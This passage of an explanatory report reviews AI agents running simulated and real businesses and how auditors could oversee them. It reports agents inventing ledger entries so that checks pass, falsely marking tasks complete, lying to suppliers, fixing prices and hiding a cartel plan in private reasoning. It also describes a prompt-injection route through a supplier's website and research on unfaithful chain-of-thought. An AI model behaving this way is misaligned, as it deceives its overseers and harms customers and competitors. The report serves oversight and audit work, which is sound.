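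The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to customers who asked, and for a while told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. A manager would have noticed the false account within days, because the money wouldn't have arrived. The loss on the cubes would have taken longer to notice, because a sales report would have shown them selling well unless it listed the purchase price next to the sale price.

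In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop got newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a second agent as chief executive. It mostly stopped selling at a loss. Anthropic gave more credit to the tools and to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment.

A similar pair of agents did much worse that month at a kiosk for Wall Street Journal journalists. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent running the kiosk had $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The only approver was another agent, which didn't stop these purchases. Anyone who read the supplier invoices would have seen them at once.

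Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents made all the business decisions for the machines, and people helped with physical tasks for a fee. These trials involve real money and customers, but the sums are small, and many of the customers work in AI, which may make them unusually forgiving.

### Simulated companies

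Simulations let researchers test models on larger businesses and repeat the tests. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers, and had each model run it three times, for 500 simulated days each time. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds development and negotiates with large customers, using 34 tools and a database much like a real firm's. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations, support tickets and social media. The score is the cash left on the last day.

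| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | not reported |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only the top three models in the table finished any run with more than they started with. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules beat them all. The comparison slightly favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings for it on the simulator and reported the best one, while the models had to learn the market during their runs.

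Most of the failures were easy to see. GPT-5.5's company had $6.58 million at one point in its best run, and any owner checking the bank balance would have noticed the money draining away. The agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and some of the weakest models' early forecasts were far off. A manager who compared these with the results could have known within two months that the agent didn't understand the business.

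The successes are harder to judge. In its best run, Opus 4.8's company lost all its customers partway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420. Only the final cash counted and the business would end on day 500, so it made sense to stop spending on it. A manager who saw only the $11 million in the bank would probably be pleased, without knowing that the company had lost its customers.

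*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on running an import and export shop, using real products and supplier prices from Alibaba.com. The agent starts with $80,000. It chooses suppliers and countries, applies for the approvals it needs to sell there, sets prices, advertises and answers buyers. On average over ten runs, the models finished with between $20,856 (MiniMax M2.5) and $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). About half of all runs lost money. The researchers' own strategy, which used only information the agents could also see, made $436,195.

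Many of the losses came from poor pricing. In one run, MiniMax M2.5's agent charged the same price for a product in every country, although it had noted that shipping and tariffs differed. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than the product cost to buy and deliver. A manager who only counted orders would not have seen the losses. The pump manufacturer could make the same mistake by billing an acid pump at the price of a standard one. It would find out when someone compared the invoice with the parts list, or when margins came in low at the end of the quarter.

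The stronger agents sometimes repaired their own mistakes. On day 19, one of GPT-5.5's shops had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. The agent stopped the script it had been using, sold off slow products, paused advertising and kept the shop going. A human manager might have taken similar steps, but might also have asked why the agent had spent all its cash.

### A company of agents

MiniCorp resembles an integrated AI system more closely, because it divides the work among departments. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built an online retailer staffed entirely by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent may propose certain kinds of decision, and an agent acting as chief executive approves or rejects them. For example, the quality engineer can detect a faulty batch, but only the supply chain agent can put it on hold.

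The chief executive rejected 29 percent of proposals on restocking and logistics, 25 percent on advertising and pricing, and 13 percent on quality problems. It rejected a larger share of the proposals that cost money, although nobody had told it to. These rates don't show whether it rejected the right proposals. It also runs on the same model as the agents it supervises, so it may miss the same errors they do.

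Zeng and colleagues then gave the company ten problems, such as a supplier sending defective goods or advertising that continued after a product had sold out. They ran each problem twice, for eight simulated weeks each time. In 11 of the 20 runs, an agent proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. In four others, the company did part of what was needed.

In one failure particularly relevant to oversight, the supply agent noticed that 19 products were still on sale with no stock and asked the demand agent to pause them. The demand agent sent detailed replies full of data and marked the task as complete without pausing any products. A manager reading the task list would have seen the task as finished and might not have learned otherwise until customers complained. Comparing the products on sale with the stock figures would have revealed the problem the same day.

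The company's actions also depended heavily on what people had told it to value. In one pair of 26-week runs, three of the agents in one company had instructions to accept early advertising losses to gain later sales, and the other company had no such instructions. The first made $1,913 after advertising and the second lost $7. Neither figure accounts for refunds, overheads or written-off stock, so the real profit could be lower, and one pair of runs isn't much evidence.

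### Keeping the books

Bad management usually shows up in a shop's accounts if someone other than the manager keeps them. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested whether AI models could keep a company's accounts. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes the test, AccountingBench, which uses a year of financial records from a real software company. The models had to close the books for each month in turn, and Penrose compared their figures with an accountant's.

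In the first month, the best models came within 1 percent of the accountant's figures. Their errors carried over each month, and Penrose reported that they exceeded 15 percent by the end of the year. When a balance didn't reconcile, some models added unrelated or invented transactions until the check passed.

Invented entries are harder to find than ordinary mistakes because they hide the discrepancy that would alert a manager. If the pump manufacturer's bank account and ledger differ by $4,500, the controller normally sees the difference and asks about it. An invented payment makes the two agree, so she may not discover it until a supplier disputes a balance or an auditor asks for the invoice, which could be most of a year later. A one-month trial would also have reassured her, because the system's records were accurate for only the first month.

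Penrose ran this test in mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about current models. Models still make errors in newer tests. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarises FinBalance, in which models turn source documents into ledger entries and then into a balance sheet. The balance sheets the models reported often differed from the ones their own entries would produce. An ERP system should prevent this failure, because it calculates the balance sheet from the entries, but it can't prevent a plausible entry that matches no document.

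DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general AI models on 101 accounting tasks, and the best got 77.3 percent right, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. The best model reached 84.2 percent in DualEntry's later edition, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). DualEntry has a commercial reason to show that general models aren't enough. Still, that model failed about one task in six, far more than the 1 percent assumed for each step of the pump order.

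### When a good result hides a broken rule

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents follow rules while completing business tasks. Its 50 tasks are based on the workflows of a large payments company. The agent has 601 business tools and 789 documents, some of them out of date, and has to get information and approvals from a simulated customer. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows the rules throughout, so an agent that pays the right supplier the right amount still fails if it breaks a rule along the way.

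In one example, an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, which empties the account, and later refunds bring the balance back above $20. The closing balance meets the minimum, but the agent broke the rule when it paid the bill. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash committed this kind of violation in four of its 150 runs. The runs in the table's third column would have looked like successes to someone who checked only the final result.

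| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Of these, runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97 of 150 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 70 of 150 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 of 150 | 14 |

Hidden violations made up 22 percent of apparent successes for Qwen3.8-27B, but about 5 percent for GPT-6 Sol. The lower rate is encouraging, although eight of Qwen's 14 hidden violations were attempts to act before approval that the software blocked. A firm would want to know about these attempts, but they did no damage.

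Suppose the pump manufacturer's bank requires it to keep $100,000 in its account at all times. The system pays a supplier at noon, the balance drops to $70,000, and a customer's payment restores it at three. A daily cash report wouldn't show the breach, but an alert on every balance change would. The alert is easy to set up, but someone has to know that the rule applies all day.

GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 40 percent of the tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt was 61.3 percent, so if every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded all three times on about 23 percent of them. It seems to handle some tasks reliably and fail others repeatedly. A firm could use that pattern to decide which tasks to leave to people.

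Many failures happened because the AI did not get the necessary facts from the customer. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash everything the customer knew at the start, its success rate rose from 43.3 to 70 percent. The pump manufacturer's system made a similar mistake with the distributor's question about 100 pumps.

### How fast the results have changed

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the original simulation, gives the longest series of comparable scores. The agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

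Futurism reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had averaged just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic says the record came from competitive play, so it may not be strictly comparable with the other scores. If the scores are comparable, the best one doubled within about a year but is still less than a fifth of the human estimate.

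CEO-Bench shows a bigger jump between neighbouring models. The best run of GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 340 times as much cash as the best run of GPT-5.5, yet each model went bankrupt in two of its three runs. A firm considering such a system would care about the bad runs at least as much as the best one. Three runs per model are too few to measure how often bad runs happen, but they give no sign that reliability improved as fast as the best result.

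Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier Claude models but behaved better. Some of the earlier models' earnings had come from false statements to suppliers.

### False quotes and price cartels

Claude World, a blog about Anthropic's models, gives an example from Opus 4.6. The agent told a supplier that it was a loyal customer, ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got a 40 percent price cut. But it was also buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with this supplier. It also quoted competitors' prices for chips that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

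If the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent did this, the purchase order would list 50 seals at $54 instead of $90. The three-way match would pass, and the purchasing manager might be pleased with the saving. No report on prices or stock would reveal the false claim. To discover it, she would have to compare the agent's messages with the firm's actual purchases, or wait for the supplier to find out and complain.

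Agents also agreed on prices with their competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can write to each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50, and cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

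There are a few measured rates:

- In other simulations run by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models had the same tendency.
- In the contest with Sol, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, as TechFeed reports from TechCrunch. Opus 5 ended one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week.
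- In Business Arena, MiniMax M2.5 sold goods without the required approvals 22.7 times per run and paid $51,750 in fines. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations.

The MiniMax violations look like incompetence, since that model also earned the least. The false quotes and the cartels do not, because the agents planned them and they brought in money. Fable 5 followed every approval rule in Business Arena, where breaking one led to a fine, but it fixed prices in most runs of a simulation where nobody enforced the law. A firm that tested Fable 5 only on rules the software enforces would have concluded that it was safe.

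Reading an agent's messages may not be enough to catch this. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* describes how Fable 5 turned down a cartel, writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The plan was in the model's private reasoning, which a firm may not keep or read. Matching a rival's public price isn't necessarily illegal, but in other passages Fable 5 described its plan in terms of "plausible deniability".

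These rates may not carry over to real firms. The models were told to end with as much money as possible. They also knew they were in a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, so they may have behaved as they would in a game rather than in a real business. Andon Labs' co-founder replies that nobody has established that models reliably distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues add that an AI model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore, so lying may be more profitable there than in practice.

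Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 found the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. This can be consistent with the 11 broken agreements, because the audit covers many situations, whereas the Arena puts a model under competitive pressure with a profit goal and no enforcement. A purchasing agent could face conditions closer to the Arena's than the audit's, particularly if the firm judges it on the prices it gets.

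A model can win without breaking the rules. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article's source is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was praising his own model, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Fable 5 then behaved worse and also did poorly. So far there is no clear trade-off between honesty and profit.

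### What a profit score leaves out

A profit score measures how much money an agent ended with, not whether a person could have followed what the agent was doing, corrected it, or stopped it in time. Violations also count in the score like any other expense. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro paid about $2,900 in fines per run and gained over $108,000, so the fines hardly affected its first-place ranking.

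More profitable agents can be harder to oversee. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 5,200 calls to the shop's tools, while MiniMax M2.5, which earned the least, made 194. If each careful check took eight minutes, a person would need 26 hours to review MiniMax's calls and almost 700 hours to review Gemini's. Many of those calls only looked up information, so the reviewer could skip them. But the stronger agents also write their own programs to set prices or predict cancellations, and one mistake in such a program affects every product it covers.

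These tests keep better records than most firms. MiniCorp stores every message, query and decision along with the agent responsible, and Pan and colleagues can trace a gain or loss back to the action that caused it. Researchers could use such records to test oversight directly, by giving a finance manager the monthly reports of a simulated firm and counting how many of the agents' failures she finds and how many simulated weeks it takes her. None of these benchmarks does this. BizAgentBench comes closest, but its checks are programs written by people who already knew which rules mattered.

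The simulations also leave out much of what makes a real business dangerous to run without supervision. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers, but no fraudster who spends months learning which invoices the system pays without review. The journalists' kiosk, where real people tried to mislead the agent, produced some of the worst results. Business Arena charges about $2,300 for each violation and lets the shop stay open, while a real regulator could close it. The simulations also have no employees like the warehouse clerk at the pump manufacturer, who can refuse to sign for a delivery that never came.

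Tests this short usually miss rare events. If a loss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, a 500-day test has about a 13 percent chance of including it. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the market stays the same. Chen and colleagues started all three runs of each model from the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, and Business Arena's ten runs share one set of market conditions. An agent could do well in every run because the market never produced the event that would have ruined it.

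## What an auditor can and cannot reconstruct

A company's auditor usually arrives months after the events and has to work from whatever records the company kept, whereas researchers who test agents in a simulation can look up every event afterwards. How much the auditor can find out depends on what the records contain and who produced them.

### How an audit follows a payment

An auditor gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. She can't check everything, so she picks some figures, such as a $4,500 payment for seals, and follows the audit trail back to the supporting documents. She also checks delivery notes against the ledger to find purchases the firm never recorded.

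She then tests the controls. PCAOB staff guidance refers to the auditor's duty to understand how a company initiates, authorizes, processes and records certain transactions. If the firm relies on the purchasing manager's approval, she samples orders and checks whether the manager approved each one before it went out. If the control works, she can examine fewer payments directly.

The auditor also has to judge how independent her evidence is. A statement straight from the bank is stronger evidence than a payment list from the payables clerk, because the clerk can't change the bank's records.

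Now suppose the pump manufacturer's agents made the payment. In March the usual supplier ran out of acid-resistant seals. The purchasing agent found another supplier online, created a record with its bank details, and ordered 50 seals at $90. The system recorded the delivery, approved the invoice and paid. The order was under the $5,000 limit, so no person took part. The auditor picks this payment to check the following January.

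| What she wants to know | What she finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the seals arrive? | A delivery record created by the system | A count by someone in the warehouse |
| Is the supplier genuine? | A supplier record created by the purchasing agent | A check by someone who doesn't buy |
| Who authorized the purchase? | The spending limit as it stands in January | The limit in March, and who set it |
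| Why this supplier? | The agent's written explanation | A way to confirm it |
| Does the approval control work? | The model the firm uses now | The model that approved this invoice |

The order, delivery record, invoice and payment all agree, so an auditor who only compared the documents would find nothing wrong.

### One system on both sides of a control

In a common type of fraud, an employee invents a supplier, approves its invoices and pays the money into his own account. Segregation of duties makes this hard because he would need at least one colleague's help. PYMNTS warns that an AI agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments collapses these controls into "a single attack surface". At the pump manufacturer, the agent may buy only from approved suppliers, but this doesn't restrict it because it can add suppliers to the approved list.

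An auditor could easily miss a failure in segregation of duties, because ERP software typically enforces it by login. The purchasing agent and the payables agent have different logins, so a report on conflicting access rights would show no conflicts. Yet the same orchestrator directs both agents, they may run on the same model, and one employee may be able to rewrite the instructions for both. The auditor therefore has to find out who can change the agents as well as what each login can do. COSO advises firms to separate the ability to configure an AI tool from the authority to approve its output.

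An agent has no use for $4,500, so it presumably poses little risk of stealing for itself, but an outsider could use it to steal. COSO's list of generative AI risks includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI model will read. A fake supplier could put a line on its website telling AI purchasing agents to approve it. When people did the work, the supplier would have had to fool the buyer, the payables clerk and the controller.

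The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) suggests that audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor) ask where AI or redesigned workflows may be weakening segregation of duties. It also warns of "invisible AI", which is built into ordinary tools such as ERP systems and may influence the accounts without the company noticing. An auditor who doesn't know that an AI agent created a supplier record has no reason to ask who can change that agent.

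### What the log contains

An agent's log can be a much better record than a buyer's memory. It can include the forecast the agent read, the web pages it searched and the time of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. It recommends that the firm using the agent protect the log against tampering.

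However, many existing logs were designed for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a log can be technically complete without showing who authorized an action or which policy allowed it. For the seals, the log would show the amount and the supplier's account number, but perhaps not who had let the agent add suppliers. If the firm raised the spending limit to $8,000 in June and the software overwrote the old value, the auditor would see only the new one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, warns that without records from the time, an auditor can only guess which piece of information caused an action.

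The auditor also needs to know whether the log is complete. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes that firms record the entire chain from the original mandate to the final reconciliation, but acknowledges that such a record can't prove that nothing happened outside the system. Someone independent has to check for such activity. This is fairly easy for payments, because the auditor can compare the log with the bank's statement, which lists every payment. But no outsider records when an agent raises a limit or changes a supplier's details.

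*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to people who don't need them. It recommends showing each person only what they need from the log. In a dispute, that would be the minimum evidence required to settle it.

Even with a good log, the auditor may not be able to repeat the decision. By January the vendor may have replaced the model that chose the supplier in March. If she gives the same inputs to the new model, she learns only what the new model would do. Even the old model might not have given the same answer twice, since its outputs are probabilistic. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that, in general, nobody can faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from the saved state of the system, so the firm has to record the reasoning at the time of the decision.

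An update also limits what a control test can show. If the auditor tests 40 approvals from before June and the vendor changes the model in June, her results are weak evidence about later approvals. COSO notes that models and settings sometimes change without visible notice. For important processes, it advises firms to keep logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and settings. With those logs, the auditor would at least know to test the two periods separately.

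### A readable explanation may not give the true cause

Suppose the firm did keep everything, including the search results in order and the agent's explanation for its choice. The agent explained that the usual supplier couldn't deliver before March 20, and this one could deliver by March 12 at the same price. Both dates are correct. But perhaps the agent would have chosen whichever supplier came first in its search results. The auditor then has a complete log and a readable, accurate explanation, but still doesn't have the true cause of the choice.

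Researchers have tested how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, mentions what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and inserted hints that pointed to an answer, such as the user's own suggestion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of cases in which its reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size affected this share less than how developers had trained it.

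In 2025 a different team had found lower rates with the same kinds of hint, 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The gap between the two DeepSeek models suggests that these rates can improve, but Young warns that the measurement is uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

His most useful finding for an auditor is that, by a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases but in their answers in only about 28.6 percent. A firm that saves the agent's final explanation but not its reasoning may therefore be discarding the better evidence.

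Models may also mention some influences much more often than others. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If a purchasing agent behaved the same way, an auditor would see most of the bad advice it received but almost none of the good advice it relied on.

Written reasoning has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model probably needs its reasoning more for a long reconciliation, where each step uses the result of the last, than for the choice between two suppliers. The paper also cites newer work showing that models often keep writing reasoning long after their answer is settled.

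An auditor could test an explanation by changing the supposed deciding factor and running the decision again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with their own explanations, describes this approach. In the seal example, she would change the usual supplier's delivery date to March 10. If the agent still picked the new supplier, the delivery date probably wasn't the deciding factor. She needs the March model for this test, because running it on the current model would test a different agent's explanation.

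For many of the auditor's questions, the true cause of an agent's decision doesn't matter. If 50 seals arrived and the firm paid $4,500 for them, the figure in the accounts is right whatever the agent's reasons were. Auditors have never been able to verify a human buyer's reasons either, and people also give reasons that aren't the real ones. The cause matters more when a figure depends on judgment, such as the value of surplus pumps that may never sell, or when the auditor has found one bad decision and wants to know how many similar ones there are. An agent that favors the first search result will do so for every part it buys, and suppliers may eventually notice.

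### When one vendor supplies the evidence and the check

The pump manufacturer could buy its purchasing, matching and payment agents from one vendor, along with an assistant that tests the company's controls. The vendor's software would then produce the transactions, check them and summarize the results for the auditor. Agreement among these tools would be weaker evidence if they all ran on the same model, as it would be when one agent checks another.

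If an audit firm and its client use the same AI model, the auditor's software may repeat the client's mistakes. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, lists automatic matching of documents to samples among the current and potential uses of AI in audits. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte are adopting agentic AI, sometimes in partnership with technology companies such as Nvidia.

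The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is more favorable to such checks. It says that a second model can catch errors the first one misses, and that even the same model can usefully review its own work if its instructions give it different priorities. This is reasonable for mistakes of attention, such as a skipped page, but a second look seems less likely to help when the model can't read a smudged number. COSO's version uses independent models, which is safer, though the auditor would have to find out which models the client's vendor uses. The FRC notes that audit firms usually can't examine a model's training data and may not be able to see how other purchased components work, so they may have to test the outputs more.

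The best evidence comes from outside this software. An auditor can get a statement directly from the bank, ask the seal supplier what it shipped, and count the stock in the warehouse. A count in January won't show whether all 50 seals arrived in March if the firm has since used most of them, but it can show whether the current stock records are right.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office trusted its accounting records over the people who questioned them. In about September 1999, it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software with no AI, and some of its bugs made money appear to be missing from a branch's accounts.

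The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that the Horizon accounting system could produce false losses and gains. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make such errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

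The Post Office made postmasters pay for the apparent losses. Between 2000 and 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for theft, false accounting or fraud, using Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing. Public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that didn't exist. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and the inquiry reports that despair is said to have driven some to suicide.

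Fujitsu replaced the original version in 2010, but its successor also produced false losses. About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in 2019 a judge accepted their main arguments. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The inquiry's remaining five volumes, which will cover who knew what and when, are still to come. In July 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing.

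Something similar could happen on a small scale at the pump manufacturer, if 45 seals arrive and the system records 50, the number on the shipping notice. Five seals then seem to be missing from the shelf. The records all agree, and the warehouse clerk has no evidence beyond his own account. A manager who treats the records as proof will conclude that the clerk lost or stole the seals. Before accusing him, the manager should look for evidence that the system didn't produce, such as a photograph of the opened box or a shipping weight.

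The Horizon case also shows why a customer needs to know about faults the vendor's staff have found, and why complaints from the people who do the work are evidence about the software. When many clerks at different firms report the same unexplained shortage, the software is a more likely cause than widespread theft. An AI system might make a false accusation of theft more convincing, because it can add a fluent explanation of how the seals went missing.

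The comparison has limits. The Post Office pursued postmasters for the shortfalls and brought many of the prosecutions itself, while a typical manufacturer would write off five seals. Horizon also put false figures in the accounts of people who could not correct the program. A purchasing agent's errors mostly cost the firm that chose it, so the firm has a reason to look for them.

### Testing every transaction

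Software can also make audits much better. The pump manufacturer records 2,000 transactions a day, or 500,000 in a year of 250 working days. An auditor who reads 60 of them sees about one in 8,000. Software can compare all 500,000 with their supporting documents and look for patterns that can't be seen in any single document.

For example, it could list every supplier whose bank details changed shortly before a payment, or every pair of orders for the same part that together exceed the spending limit. The second search would find the two orders of 50 seals that the agent placed after mistaking a distributor's question for an order. The auditor could then ask why the firm needed 100 seals in one week. A random sample of 60 would almost certainly have missed both orders.

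The FRC cautions that an auditor may learn less about each item by testing a whole population than by doing traditional work on a sample. With a sample, she might call the supplier about each invoice. Software that checks all the invoices usually only compares records with one another, so it would still miss the five seals that never arrived.

Following up the results also takes time. If the software flags half a percent of the firm's transactions as unusual, someone has to investigate 2,500 cases, which takes 333 hours at eight minutes each. The firm could have an AI agent sort the cases and send only the worst to people, but then the auditor would have to test that agent too.

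A good audit would probably use software to compare every record, and the auditor would spend the time saved on counting stock, calling suppliers and examining the agents' permissions. An audit firm that used the savings only to cut its price would lose much of the benefit.

### What the rules require

In the United States, section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) requires management at public companies to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires larger companies to have their auditor evaluate and attest to that assessment. Both requirements apply whether a person or an AI agent posts the accounting entries.

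The second requirement may soon apply to far fewer companies. Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that the SEC wants to keep it only for the largest companies, and to raise the threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares. According to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of the roughly 6,000 companies that file on domestic forms would be exempt. Some of these companies are exempt already, and together they account for only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* adds that management would still have to make its own assessment.

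The SEC's new threshold for requiring an auditor's attestation of a company's controls was still a proposal in August 2026. The Center for Audit Quality's advisory council of audit committee members called the attestation an important protection for investors and the threshold too broad. If the SEC adopts the change, a mid-sized manufacturer could hand its payments to AI agents without an outside auditor having to give an opinion on its controls, though the auditor would still examine its accounts.

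According to CalCPA, the California accountants' association, the PCAOB has a research project on data and technology, but auditors who use AI still work mostly under its older standards. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho says the PCAOB has fallen behind. The following spring, AI was near the top of the agenda in dozens of letters to the board's new leadership, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

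Fieldguide, which sells audit software, explains that under the older standards, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what work was done and how the evidence supports the conclusion, even if AI drafted the file. From December 15, 2026, auditors will have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the file, down from 45.

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its March guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. But the guidance covers the tools that auditors use, not the agents that run their clients' purchasing. It suggests that a tool show its chain of thought so that auditors don't misinterpret its output. The chain of thought should help auditors follow the output, but given Young's results, they shouldn't treat it as proof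 of how the tool reached that output.

COSO's guidance on generative AI, published a month earlier, applies more directly to the pump manufacturer because it distinguishes between firms that rely on AI for a control and firms that don't. Suppose an agent matches an invoice with its documents, and the controller approves the payment after looking only at the agent's result. The firm is relying on AI, and should keep the prompt, the settings, the model version and enough evidence to show that the control works. If she repeats the match herself on a sample of invoices and documents her review, the firm isn't relying on AI for the control and can keep less evidence. A three-person department with 43 seconds per transaction will mostly be relying on the agent, even if its approval log shows that a person approved the payments.

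EY, one of the largest audit firms, reads the guidance as requiring evidence of how AI shapes a judgment, as well as checks on the final output. A firm can collect the agent's written reasoning, but the research on hints suggests it shouldn't rely on that alone. COSO's advice to treat a model's outputs as unproven claims also makes sense for the model's explanations of its own reasons.

### What finance chiefs and auditors ask for

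The finance executives and the auditor that CFO Upside interviewed want firms to settle most of this before an AI posts entries. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software wants firms to be able to trace each output to the underlying transaction and accounting rule, handle exceptions and reverse mistakes. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, wants controls over what agents can do, who may modify them and how people review their work. Like COSO, he would have different employees configure the tools and approve the results.

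Quiambao adds that the human reviewer must understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it, and that the company must document the review. The controller at the pump manufacturer could meet the documentation requirement with a click. To meet the other two requirements, she would need to see the forecast behind the order for seals and have enough time to read it.

Both men's requirements leave room for automation. COSO gives an example in which an agent posts reconciliations by itself when its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. More than one person has to approve any change to the threshold, and the firm then samples the new entries to check that they are still accurate. An auditor could test most of this arrangement without knowing why the model matched a particular entry, because the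 threshold, the approvals and the samples all leave records.

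## Controls that keep authority with people

COSO's arrangement works only if the agent can't raise its own threshold or post entries some other way. The pump manufacturer can guard against this in several ways. Suppose its purchasing agent orders the 50 seals, its matching agent compares the documents, and its payment agent sends the $4,500.

### Limits outside the model

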